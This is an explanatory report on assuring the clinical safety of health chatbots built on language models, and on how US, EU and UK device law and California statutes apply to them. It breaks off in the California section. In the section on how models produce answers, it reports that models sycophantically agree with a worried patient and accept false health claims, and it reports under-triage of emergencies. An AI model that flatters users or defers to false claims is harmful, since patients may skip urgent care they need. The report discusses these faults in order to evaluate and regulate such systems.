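# Clinical safety assurance of AI health chatbots: the rules, professional duties and tests for medical advice from large language models

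## What health chatbots are and what has to be assured

A health chatbot is a conversational system that uses a large language model to answer people's health questions. This includes chatbots that weren't designed for medicine, because people ask them medical questions too. A large language model is software trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of a piece of text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such systems familiar. People now ask them what a rash might be, what a blood test result means, and whether a pain needs urgent attention.

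Usually no clinician takes part in a conversation with a health chatbot. Clinical safety assurance means showing, with evidence that others can inspect, that a chatbot is acceptably safe for how people use it. Who must do this, and how much of it they can do, depends a good deal on the kind of product.

### General-purpose, consumer health and provider chatbots

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are intended for any topic. A person can use the same chatbot to draft a cover letter and to discuss chest pain, and the screen may not show when the conversation has become medical.

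Unlike general-purpose chatbots, consumer health products have a stated health purpose and usually draw on the user's own data. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, distinguish them by their sustained focus on health, their use of personal disclosures and their potential to shape health decisions. The best-known example is ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) described a separate space inside ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. OpenAI opened it to a small group from a waitlist and excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI said the product was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and was meant to support clinicians' care without replacing it. This wording matters because a product's intended purpose,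 meaning the use its maker states in claims, labels and instructions, largely determines whether medical device law applies.

OpenAI ended this separation when it began a general US rollout on 23 July 2026, letting ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. It made the change because people with early access had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the dedicated area, as it reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The consumer health product is therefore less distinct from the general-purpose chatbot than the product names suggest, and an evaluator who had tested only the January health space would have missed most of the early users' health conversations. OpenAI's current help page, *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), still limits the feature to the United States and rules out clinical use by healthcare providers, for whom OpenAI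 sells separate versions. ChatGPT can read a connected record but cannot change it.

Clinics and health services also give chatbots to their own patients. Hartford HealthCare, a health system in Connecticut, piloted PatientGPT in March 2026 with the clinical AI company K Health. The chatbot runs in the patient portal and reads the patient's record. It explains lab results, flags possible drug interactions and helps book appointments, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). A second system, Atlantic Health, adopted it in August (Pennic, *Atlantic Health and K Health Embed PatientGPT into MyChart*, 2026). Epic, the medical records company, has built a rival called Emmie, which Sutter Health in California and Reid Health in Indiana have piloted.

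Some provider tools have limited functions. Two public health networks in the Canadian province of New Brunswick give certain patients answers drawn from approved material, according to EconoTimes' *New Brunswick Health Networks Add AI Answers to Patient Care Apps* (2026). Other tools are more closely involved in urgent decisions. Duke Cancer Institute is extending an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line to all eight of its North Carolina sites. Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that a pilot there had cut the share of calls going straight to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds.

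### How many people ask

The most detailed recent survey is the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026). Of the 3,488 US adults surveyed in late June 2026, 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to figure out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The last group is the most exposed to bad advice about urgency. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, though NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports the biggest recent increases among people aged 45 and older and first-time users.

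Other US surveys found similar rates, though their questions were worded differently. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) puts use in the past year at 32%. *Rock Health Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the investment firm Rock Health also found 32% when it polled 8,000 adults in December 2025, up from 16% a year earlier. Clinicians are still a far more common source. PBS noted that about 8 in 10 adults in KFF's poll had sought health information from a professional in the past year.

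Company figures are much larger and need more careful reading, because some count people and others count messages. OpenAI reported that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness in January 2026, and more than 300 million in July. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* gave the company's figure of 40 million people a day, along with its estimate that healthcare makes up over 5% of all messages. These figures cover ChatGPT as a whole, though some accounts have attributed the 40 million to ChatGPT Health, which then had a waitlist. In March 2026, Microsoft reported 50 million consumer health questions a day across its Copilot products, according to Digital Health Insights' *Guidance for patient use of AI is in the works* (2026).

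Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed a year of ChatGPT conversations, from July 2025 to June 2026, shared by a US panel of 73,852 volunteers. Health was the most common of 28 subjects and the main topic of 10.2% of conversations. A broader count that includes emotional support reaches 22%. Health's share peaks at around five and six in the morning, when most clinics are shut. US users also ask about healthcare for other people, sending over 40 million such messages a week in October 2026, according to an OpenAI estimate reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026).

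### How a model produces an answer

A language model learns patterns from its training text and uses them to predict and generate new text, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025). The chatbot's software splits the conversation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete.

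Suppose a reply about stomach pain has got as far as "You should", and the model gives "see" a probability of 60%, "go" 25% and "rest" 5%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The token the software picks then influences the rest of the sentence. Developers shift these probabilities with further training, much of it on people's ratings of sample answers, and product makers shift them again with standing instructions that the user never sees. Many current models also write out intermediate working before they reply, or search for documents and quote from them. Both methods help, but the model still writes the working and the final summary of the search results one token at a time.

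Several ordinary software testing methods don't work well for answers produced this way. A tester can try every entry that a conventional form accepts, but can't try everything a frightened person might type into a chatbot. Users may misspell words, leave out facts or mention the important symptom only in their fifth message. Epic's head of research and development told Palmer (2026), in *Hospitals roll out chatbots, looking to reclaim their role*, that the company could not simply write a script and declare everything tested. Epic instead built an automated test suite and had developers try to push Emmie into uses it was not meant for, a practice known as red-teaming. The order in which users give facts also matters, because new information partway through a conversation changes the output.

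Because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same message can also produce different answers on different runs. If a chatbot gives dangerously mild advice on one particular case in 5% of runs, a tester who tries the case once will probably see nothing wrong. Ten independent tries have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of exposing the fault, and it takes 59 to raise that chance to 95%. If 1,000 patients send the same message, about 50 will get the bad advice. Makers can turn the randomness down, but a patient who words the question differently may still get a different answer.

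Prediction also produces confabulations, or hallucinations, which are fluent false statements. A made-up drug interaction reads just like a real one because the model produces both in the same way. Liu and Liu cite a 2025 evaluation of clinical summaries written by language models, which found hallucinations in 1.47% of outputs and clinically significant omissions in 3.45%. They caution that these rates may not apply to open conversation. The rates probably do differ there, because a summariser has the source text, while a chatbot often has only what the patient thought to mention. Omissions deserve as much attention as false statements, since a patient may notice an odd claim but is unlikely to notice a missing warning. Most users lack the training to check for either.

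Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. People tend to rate answers more highly when the answers match their own view, so training on ratings can teach a model to go along with the user. A patient who writes "it's only indigestion, isn't it?" makes it more likely that the model will agree. Digital Health Insights described research in which models readily accepted false health claims, especially inside what looked like a genuine clinical note. Deferring to an official-looking text is a somewhat different fault from deferring to a worried patient, but a chatbot that reads medical records is open to both.

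Finally, the model changes. Mount Sinai researchers ran the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health and found that it often understated the urgency of emergencies, but they assessed it at a single point in time. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) acknowledges that frequent updates may improve or worsen performance. Different users may also get different models on the same day. In July 2026, OpenAI served free users GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users had access to the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that rents its model has less control over such changes than one that runs its own. Suppliers commonly let customers stay on a fixed, dated version for a while and then retire it, and test results from the old version don't automatically hold for its replacement.

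### Who can see and change what

The rented model is called a foundation model, which is a large trained model on which others build products. Several organisations may be involved between its developer and the patient, each seeing only part of the system.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model developer | Training data, its own test results, some of the traffic from customers' products | The model itself, and when a version retires |
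| Product maker | Its instructions, tests and conversation logs, but not the training data | Instructions, reference sources, filters, the choice of model |
| Health provider | Its own patients, bookings and complaints, plus whatever logs the contract allows | Whether to offer the chatbot, to whom, and what care stands behind it |
| Clinician | The patient who turns up, and perhaps a summary of the chat | That patient's care, and whether anyone hears of a fault |
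| Patient | The reply, and their own symptoms | What they type, and whether they follow the advice |

One company can hold more than one of these positions. OpenAI develops the model and makes the product, and ChatGPT Health has no provider or clinician in the chain. At Hartford the positions are separate but not independent, because the health system owns a stake in K Health. Apple launched a research app in November 2026 that splits the work between two companies. OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians that draws on medical journals, supplies the research, and Apple's technology rewrites it in everyday language, according to ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026). An error in the app's answer could come from either company's step, and the user cannot tell which.

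The most consequential gap is that none of the five automatically finds out when a patient reads "you can manage this at home", follows the advice and gets worse. Hartford's arrangements show how much a provider monitors in practice. Clinicians read every conversation during the pilot, but for the wider launch Palmer described a plan to check a random sample of about 20 a day, with a separate AI agent reviewing them all. Laurah Turner, of the University of Cincinnati College of Medicine, asked what would happen if the chatbot under-advised a patient and the reviewing agent never flagged it.

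### Assurance, and why an examination score falls short of it

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use, in a stated setting, for as long as people use it. The evidence is usually set out in a safety case, a structured argument that a sceptical reader can follow and challenge. Calling a chatbot "acceptably" safe means accepting that some harm will occur, and it requires deciding what to compare the chatbot with. Padmanabhan Premkumar, who heads Hartford's medical group, argued to Palmer that today's care already carries risks and that patients do better with a system tied to their own providers than with "a random chatbot". That comparison is reasonable, but it needs data, and when Palmer wrote, it was still largely unknown whether these provider chatbots benefit patients.

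Accuracy on a medical exam is different from clinical safety and much narrower. An exam question supplies the relevant facts and usually a list of answers with one correct choice, whereas patients describe what they notice and then have to act on the reply. ABC News cited an Oxford study of February 2026 in which chatbots alone identified the condition in nearly 95% of test cases, while ordinary people using them did so less than 35% of the time. OpenAI has moved away from exam-style questions and grades its health models against physician-written criteria, such as whether a reply urges the user to seek care when it should. This is closer to clinical practice, but it doesn't measure what the user does after reading the reply.

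An invented example illustrates the difference. A primary care practice offers its adult patients a chatbot on its website. The chatbot asks about symptoms and then recommends self-care at home, a routine appointment, an urgent appointment or the emergency department. Advice on how urgently to seek care is called triage advice. A small software company built the chatbot on a foundation model that it rents from a large developer, and no clinician reads the conversation before the patient sees the recommendation. PatientGPT, a real chatbot, has a similar function. When patients describe their own symptoms, it switches to an intake mode that combines conversation with fixed clinical flowcharts and ends by directing them to a level of care.

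Suppose 1,000 patients use the clinic's chatbot in a month and 20 of them need the emergency department. One version of the chatbot sends all 20 to a routine appointment and gives the other 980 the right advice. Advising less urgent care than a case needs is called under-triage. This version is 98% accurate even though it misses every emergency. Another version sends all 20 to the emergency department but tells 100 of the other patients to seek more urgent care than they need, which is over-triage. Its accuracy is 90%. Most clinicians would choose the second version unless it led to so many needless visits that they crowded out patients who are really ill, a threshold that can't be determined from an accuracy score.

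## Deciding whether a health chatbot is a medical device

Whether medical device law covers a health chatbot depends mainly on the purpose its maker gives it. The steps for deciding are much the same in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. The maker establishes the intended purpose, compares it with the legal definition of a device, looks for an exclusion and then finds the risk class, which determines whether anyone outside the company has to examine the product before patients use it. The United States adds a step, because its regulator openly declines to enforce the law against some lower-risk devices.

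The wording of a claim can affect whether the clinic's symptom chatbot counts as a medical device. Suppose the software company that built it is considering three claims for the clinic's website: "general health information", "find out what your symptoms may mean" and, the boldest, "tells you whether you need emergency care". The software is the same in each case and gives four levels of triage advice.

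### United States: the definition and intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing disease or other conditions, or in curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. Software can meet this definition, but Congress excluded several kinds in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016.

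Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), a product's intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their claims and advertisements, the product's design, the circumstances in which they distribute it, and their knowledge that people use it for something they never advertised. A maker therefore can't settle the intended use through wording alone. If the FDA has already authorised a device or exempted it from premarket notification, the device doesn't acquire a new intended use solely because the firm knows that health care providers use it for something the firm never advertised. This exception doesn't obviously help a chatbot that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted and that patients use on their own.

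The same regulation also applies to the clinic. It requires a distributor or seller who intends an article for different uses from its supplier to provide labelling for the new uses. If the software company sells an information tool and the clinic tells patients to use it to decide where to go for care, the clinic may itself have given the product a new intended use.

Under the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), each software function is considered separately. It either is not a device, is a device whose requirements the agency doesn't intend to enforce, or is a device that the agency actively oversees. The clinic chatbot's symptom assessment can therefore be a device even if its appointment booking is not. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers, says that foundation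 models are generally not intended for use as devices, though applications built on them may be. The clinic's software company therefore has to determine the chatbot's status itself and can't leave that to the foundation model's developer.

The FDA's *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* lists medical dictionaries, first-aid encyclopedias and apps that help patients prepare questions for their doctor. Patient education software can also filter material to suit the individual, unless the maker intends it to perform a clinical assessment or replace a professional's judgement. A chatbot that explains what the gallbladder does would fit on this list. The clinic's chatbot probably would not, because it ends every conversation by assessing how urgently the patient needs care.

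### The exclusion for clinical decision support

Software companies often hope to use the exclusion for clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with decisions about a patient's care. The function must meet all four criteria in the Act, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG).
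2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

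A patient-facing chatbot fails the third criterion, however good its answers are. The FDA says that software functions giving recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". The exclusion depends on a trained person checking the software's recommendation before a decision is made, and a patient reading it at home has no such person.

For routine appointments, the clinic might solve this by sending the chatbot's recommendation to a nurse first, because the nurse would be the user and would have time to look at the patient's answers and the guideline behind the recommendation. This probably wouldn't work for emergencies. The FDA considers software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. Its examples of devices include software that uses ECG findings and laboratory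 results to identify patients who may be having a heart attack, even when a clinician receives the result.

Adding features can make a chatbot ineligible for the clinical decision support exemption. The FDA treats a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, regardless of why it was taken. A chatbot that assesses a patient's phone photograph of a rash would therefore fail the first criterion, even if the user were a dermatologist. A chatbot that analyses repeated readings from a continuous glucose monitor would also fail, because the readings count as a pattern, whereas a single blood glucose result counts as medical information.

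The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January to remove a stray reference to time-critical decisions. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by Covington, a law firm that advises device companies, attributes the revision to criticism from some stakeholders that the 2022 version imposed conditions the statute didn't support. The most useful relaxation is that the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a professional a single recommendation, when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. The relaxation doesn't apply to software for patients, which stays under the agency's older policies.

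### The general wellness policy

Congress also excluded software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) explains this exclusion and adds a wider policy that the agency doesn't intend to examine products intended only for general wellness if they pose a low safety risk. Claims about sleep, fitness, relaxation or weight management can qualify as general wellness.

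Some wellness claims may mention a disease. The FDA accepts a claim that software for tracking sleep and exercise may, as part of a healthy lifestyle, help a person live well with anxiety, but not a claim that it helps treat an anxiety disorder. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, the statute excludes wellness software with no link to disease from the device definition, while lifestyle software linked to a chronic disease relies on the FDA choosing not to enforce device requirements.

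The January revision allows more wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure without piercing the skin to count as wellness products. It also lets a wellness product suggest that seeing a professional may help when a reading falls outside the wellness range. The message can't name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment. For example, a product could display "Your heart rate was higher than usual this week, and a check-up may help" but not "This may be atrial fibrillation".

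This boundary is hard to apply to a chatbot because the FDA considers the user interface and functionality as well as the advertising. A sleep-coaching chatbot may have a modest label, but a user can still type "do I have sleep apnoea?" and get an answer. Whether the product stays within its label depends on how a language model responds to a question its maker didn't write. The FDA warned in 2024 that poorly controlled outputs could make it hard to confirm the bounds of a device's intended use. The boundary is easier to apply to narrower features. Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to produce personalised wellness recommendations, and told MedTech Dive that the feature needed no premarket submission.

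None of the clinic's three claims is a wellness claim in this sense, because the chatbot assesses illness. The FDA states that including a product under the policy doesn't establish that the product is safe or effective.

### Devices the FDA leaves alone

The remaining possibility for a patient-facing chatbot is enforcement discretion, which means that the chatbot is legally a device but the FDA doesn't intend, for now, to enforce device requirements against it. The FDA publishes a list of examples that it considers lower risk, and two closely resemble the clinic's chatbot. One is software that uses a checklist of common signs and symptoms to list possible conditions and advise on when to consult a professional. The other is software that takes a user through a questionnaire about signs and symptoms and recommends the most appropriate type of health care facility. Another example on the list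 covers reports for patients on drug interactions, based on their current medicines.

A software company could defensibly argue that the second example covers its triage chatbot, but relying on that reading is risky. The FDA last revised the underlying policy in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and "checklist" and "questionnaire" suggest software whose questions and answers are fixed in advance, which a language model's answers are not.

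The purpose of the policy also supports more caution. The FDA intends to oversee device functions that could put a patient's safety at risk if they failed to work as intended. A chatbot that sends a patient with a heart attack to a routine appointment has failed in this way. However, an old-fashioned symptom questionnaire can make the same mistake, and the FDA includes such questionnaires on its list of tolerated functions, so the list doesn't resolve how to treat the chatbot. The agency's *Does Device Software Functions (DSF) and Mobile Medical Applications (MMA) Guidance Apply?* is clearer about self-management tools. It limits enforcement discretion to those that don't provide specific treatment or treatment suggestions, which excludes a chatbot that tells a patient to double a dose.

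Guidance doesn't bind the FDA, and a company relying on it has no certificate to show a hospital's lawyers. The company can ask the agency for its view before launch, through a pre-submission meeting or a formal request for classification information. For a triage chatbot, asking seems well worth the delay.

### US classes and routes to market

If the FDA does enforce the rules, the next step is to classify the chatbot by risk. Class I devices are low-risk and must meet general requirements such as registration and proper labelling, but most don't need review before sale. Class II devices are moderate-risk and usually require a 510(k) notification, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market. Class III devices are high-risk and normally require premarket approval, based on evidence that the device itself is safe and effective.

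A device with nothing comparable on the market falls into Class III by default. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the De Novo route to ask the FDA to put the new device type into Class I or II and set the controls for it. This looks like the most likely route for an LLM triage chatbot. The maker could try a 510(k) by comparing the chatbot with older symptom software, but it would have to show that open-ended conversation raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

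The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper doesn't change the classes. It also leaves open which generative AI functions are devices, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

### European Union: qualification and Rule 11

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, counts software as a device only if the maker intends it for a listed medical purpose. These purposes include diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis and treatment. The intended purpose is what the maker states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation. Unlike the US rule, this definition does not expressly refer to the maker's knowledge of how people actually use the product.

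The regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, are about the most favourable part of European law for the maker of a general-purpose chatbot. Under them, software for general purposes isn't a medical device even when people use it in a healthcare setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

Under software guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national authorities, software must do more than store, transmit or simply search for data to count as a medical device. It must also do so for the benefit of individual patients and for one of the medical purposes in the definition. A chatbot that composes advice from one patient's symptoms easily meets the first two conditions, so disputes are usually about purpose. The software doesn't have to act on the body. In *Snitem* (2017), decided under the older directive, the EU's Court of Justice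 held that a function that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a device, even though a doctor makes the final decision. Unlike American law, European law therefore has no general exclusion for clinical decision support, and putting a nurse between the chatbot and the patient wouldn't exempt the clinic's product from device law.

Devices fall into Class I, IIa, IIb or III, in order of rising risk. The maker of Class I software usually declares compliance itself. Software in Class IIa or above needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The maker can then apply the CE mark and sell across the EU. The EU's AI Act treats AI devices that need a notified body as high-risk.

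Rule 11 of the regulation classifies most medical software. Software that provides information used to make diagnostic or therapeutic decisions is in Class IIa. It is in Class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in Class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration. A separate part of the rule covers software that monitors physiological processes. All other software is in Class I, but very little software that advises patients about illness can be in that class.

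Read literally, Rule 11 would put much software in Class III, because almost any wrong medical decision may cause a death in bad enough circumstances. The coordination group's guidance is less strict. It classifies software by how serious the patient's situation is and how much the software's information contributes to the decision. In a critical situation, software that diagnoses or treats is in Class III, software that drives the next step is in Class IIb, and software that only informs is in Class IIa. When the patient has no one else to ask, it is arguable whether "go to the emergency department now" drives the decision or makes it, so a notified body could reasonably disagree with a maker that has chosen the lower class.

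### United Kingdom: older rules and self-declared Class I

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on the EU directives that preceded the current EU regulation. Northern Ireland follows the current EU regulation. The British definition of a device is similar to the EU's. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, preventing, monitoring, treating or alleviating disease, and the labelling, instructions and promotional materials determine the intended purpose.

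The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies this test by function. In recent guidance on ambient voice technology, which listens to consultations and produces notes, it concluded that some products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician's review are not devices, as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The same language model could produce a consultation summary and a recommendation to a patient, but only the recommendation would fall under device law.

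British law differs from EU law most in classification, because it has no equivalent of Rule 11. Standalone software counts as an active device, and active devices are in Class I unless a more specific rule puts them higher. The relevant rule puts devices intended "to allow direct diagnosis or monitoring of vital physiological processes" in at least Class IIa. Makers of symptom software can argue that a list of possibilities, or advice on where to seek care, isn't a direct diagnosis. If they are right, they can declare the product's conformity themselves, register it with the MHRA and sell it without an assessment by an approved body, the British counterpart of a notified body.

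HTN reports that the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare found many AI devices had reached the market through self-registration, leaving a limited understanding of their risks and benefits. The Commission thought some might need more oversight than this, and wanted the definition of a medical device updated to make clearer which software the law covers. For a clinic buying a chatbot today, "registered with the MHRA" may mean only that the manufacturer has filled in the forms. The clinic would learn more by asking for the device's class, its stated intended purpose and the name of any approved body.

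Britain also accepts CE-marked devices, so a company that already has an EU certificate can use it there. An outside body will then have examined its product, whereas many competitors declare their own products safe without such a review.

### The clinic's three claims

The table applies these rules to the clinic's chatbot, assuming that the company sells it in all three places and doesn't change the software.

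| Claim | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "General health information" | Outside device law if the product only educates, but this design also assesses patients | Outside if the purpose really is general, which the triage advice contradicts | Outside on the same condition, with the same contradiction |
| "Find out what your symptoms may mean" | A device, possibly under enforcement discretion | A device in Class IIa or higher | A device, in Class I unless it allows direct diagnosis |
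| "Tells you whether you need emergency care" | A device, with discretion arguable and De Novo the likeliest route if it doesn't apply | A device, probably Class IIb, with a case for Class III | A device, with a real dispute between Class I and IIa |

The modest claim is the least reliable of the three because it doesn't describe the software. A US investigator could point to the four levels of care as evidence of what the software was designed to do. European and British authorities rely more heavily on the maker's statements, but these include the text on the chatbot's screens, and "you should see a doctor today" is hard to describe as general information. To make the modest claim honestly, the company would have to remove the triage function and perhaps have the chatbot direct anyone describing symptoms to the clinic's phone line.

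The word "may" in the middle claim makes little difference. Telling patients what their symptoms may mean still helps with diagnosis, and software can have a diagnostic purpose under EU and British law even if its answers are uncertain. In the United States, the claim closely resembles the FDA's example of a symptom checklist that lists possible conditions. The product has its best chance of enforcement discretion if it follows that example, with a limited set of questions and a reviewed list of possible conditions.

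In Europe, the emergency claim puts the chatbot in a class that needs a notified body and substantial clinical evidence. In the United States, the same claim comes close to an example on a list of products that the FDA leaves alone. Yet when the intended user is a clinician, the FDA oversees software that decides whether to transfer a suspected stroke patient to a major stroke centre as a device. It would be odd for the agency to worry more about a tool that a hospital doctor reads than about one that a frightened patient reads alone. The discrepancy is probably partly due to the age of the consumer examples, which date from when symptom checkers were simple. A company that relies on those examples for an LLM should expect the FDA to eventually distinguish LLMs from the older tools.

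### What regulators have authorised

As of about September 2026, the US FDA had not authorised any patient-facing LLM products. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but not yet a generative AI device. The FDA has granted a handful of generative AI tools its breakthrough designation, which isn't an authorisation but gives makers closer contact with the agency during development and review. MedTech Dive's examples are tools for professionals that interpret chest X-rays, draft radiology reports or analyse pathology images.

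Patients can nonetheless use an unauthorised generative AI device with the FDA's knowledge. The agency's TEMPO pilot exempts selected companies from premarket authorisation while they collect real-world data. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. Participation shows that the FDA is willing to let a company gather evidence, and the company would be wrong to advertise it as a finding that the product works.

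The EU and UK have no comparable official count, and their device registers don't sort products by the type of model inside, so it is hard to tell from public records whether any patient-facing LLM chatbot has been certified in either place. The best-known European certificate for an LLM product was issued in 2025 to Prof. Valmed, a German Class IIb tool certified to provide information to health professionals. In Britain, Limbic's earlier referral chatbot for NHS talking therapies was certified as Class IIa in 2023. Patients use it, but its purpose is to gather information and support a clinician's assessment, so its certificate has little relevance to an LLM that answers any health question directly. British Class I registrations are even harder to interpret because they involve no outside assessment.

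Patients are using chatbots despite this scarcity of authorisations. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", and that many companies are waiting for someone else to go first. The makers of the most widely used products avoid the authorisation process by disclaiming a medical purpose.

### Whether a disclaimer should settle the matter

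OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, yet a quarter of US adults in Pew's survey use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms. If a maker disclaims a use that it knows is common, should the disclaimer or the use determine whether the chatbot is legally a medical device?

There are serious reasons to rely on the maker's claims. A maker can control what it promises but has much less control over what people type. Nearly any general tool has medical uses. People search the web for symptoms and email friends about rashes, so if foreseeable medical use were enough to make a product a medical device, search engines and email services would qualify. The EU's exception for general-purpose software exists to prevent this. A stated purpose also gives regulators something to test. A company can show how well its chatbot recognises chest pain that needs an ambulance,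 but nobody can show that a chatbot is safe for everything its users might ask.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked the FDA not to extend "device" to tools or functions outside the legal definition. It also warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful products. The concern about access has some merit, because a general-purpose chatbot that had to refuse every health question until the FDA authorised it would leave many people with a web search or nothing, either of which may well be worse.

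However, a missed emergency does the same harm whatever the terms of service contain. Liu and Liu argue that oversight should depend on what a system enables users to do, because developers can otherwise avoid review by marketing a triage tool as non-clinical. The current approach also rewards vagueness. A small company that honestly claims to help with triage faces classification and possibly years of work, while a far larger competitor can avoid both by answering the same questions under a disclaimer. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not companies market them for health.

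Another problem is that European device law requires makers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse only if their product is a device. A maker that successfully disclaims a medical purpose therefore has no duty under that law to do the analysis that would show how people really use its product.

Both sides can overstate how much protection a disclaimer gives now. The MHRA's guidance on software has long held that a general disclaimer isn't acceptable when the maker states or implies medical claims elsewhere. US law lets the FDA consider design and known use, so a label was never conclusive there. MedTech Dive describes commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's current purview, which is accurate about what the agency does now, but the wording of the intended-use regulation leaves room for the FDA to try to do more. Under that regulation, known use "may" show intent but doesn't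 automatically prove it.

The clinic's chatbot is easy to classify as a medical device because it asks about symptoms, chooses a level of care and is on a medical practice's website. Regulators should give little weight to a "not intended for diagnosis" disclaimer at the bottom of the screen, because it would contradict what the chatbot does.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. What the maker has chosen to build is better evidence than the number of health questions users ask, which mostly reflects popularity. A threshold based on that number would also catch search engines. A company that merely fails to block medical questions can plausibly claim to offer a general tool. That claim becomes less plausible when the company connects patients' medical records, explains their laboratory results and trains the model to judge when a user should seek urgent care. Some of that work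 makes the chatbot safer, so a rule that counted all of it against the maker would discourage improvements patients need. A regulator could avoid this by treating safety features, such as directing people with chest pain to emergency services, differently from features that invite users to bring their symptoms and records for assessment. Under that approach, ChatGPT's connection to medical records would be a stronger reason for FDA scrutiny than the 300 million people a week who ask it about health.

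## Following the rules that apply to chatbots outside device law

A company that keeps its chatbot outside device law still has to follow rules on professional licences, honest marketing and personal data. These rules generally also apply to devices, so FDA authorisation wouldn't free the clinic's software company from them. In the United States, most of the rules written for AI come from the states. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in May that Congress had not yet passed significant legislation on AI in health care. By late July, 22 states had enacted 33 health AI laws in 2026 alone, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026).

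### California's three laws

California has long made it a crime for an unlicensed person to use words or letters that imply a health care licence. AB 489 lets the state's licensing boards enforce this ban against anyone who "develops or deploys" an AI system that uses such terms in its advertising or functionality, as LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) shows. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice. The boards can seek an injunction, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*.

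The law covers functionality, so it applies to the chatbot's replies as well as its marketing. If the clinic's chatbot signed every reply "Nurse Amy", a month with 1,000 patients would produce at least 1,000 violations. AB 489 doesn't restrict the medical content of an answer, so a chatbot can suggest a diagnosis without breaching it, provided the chatbot doesn't pose as a licensed professional.

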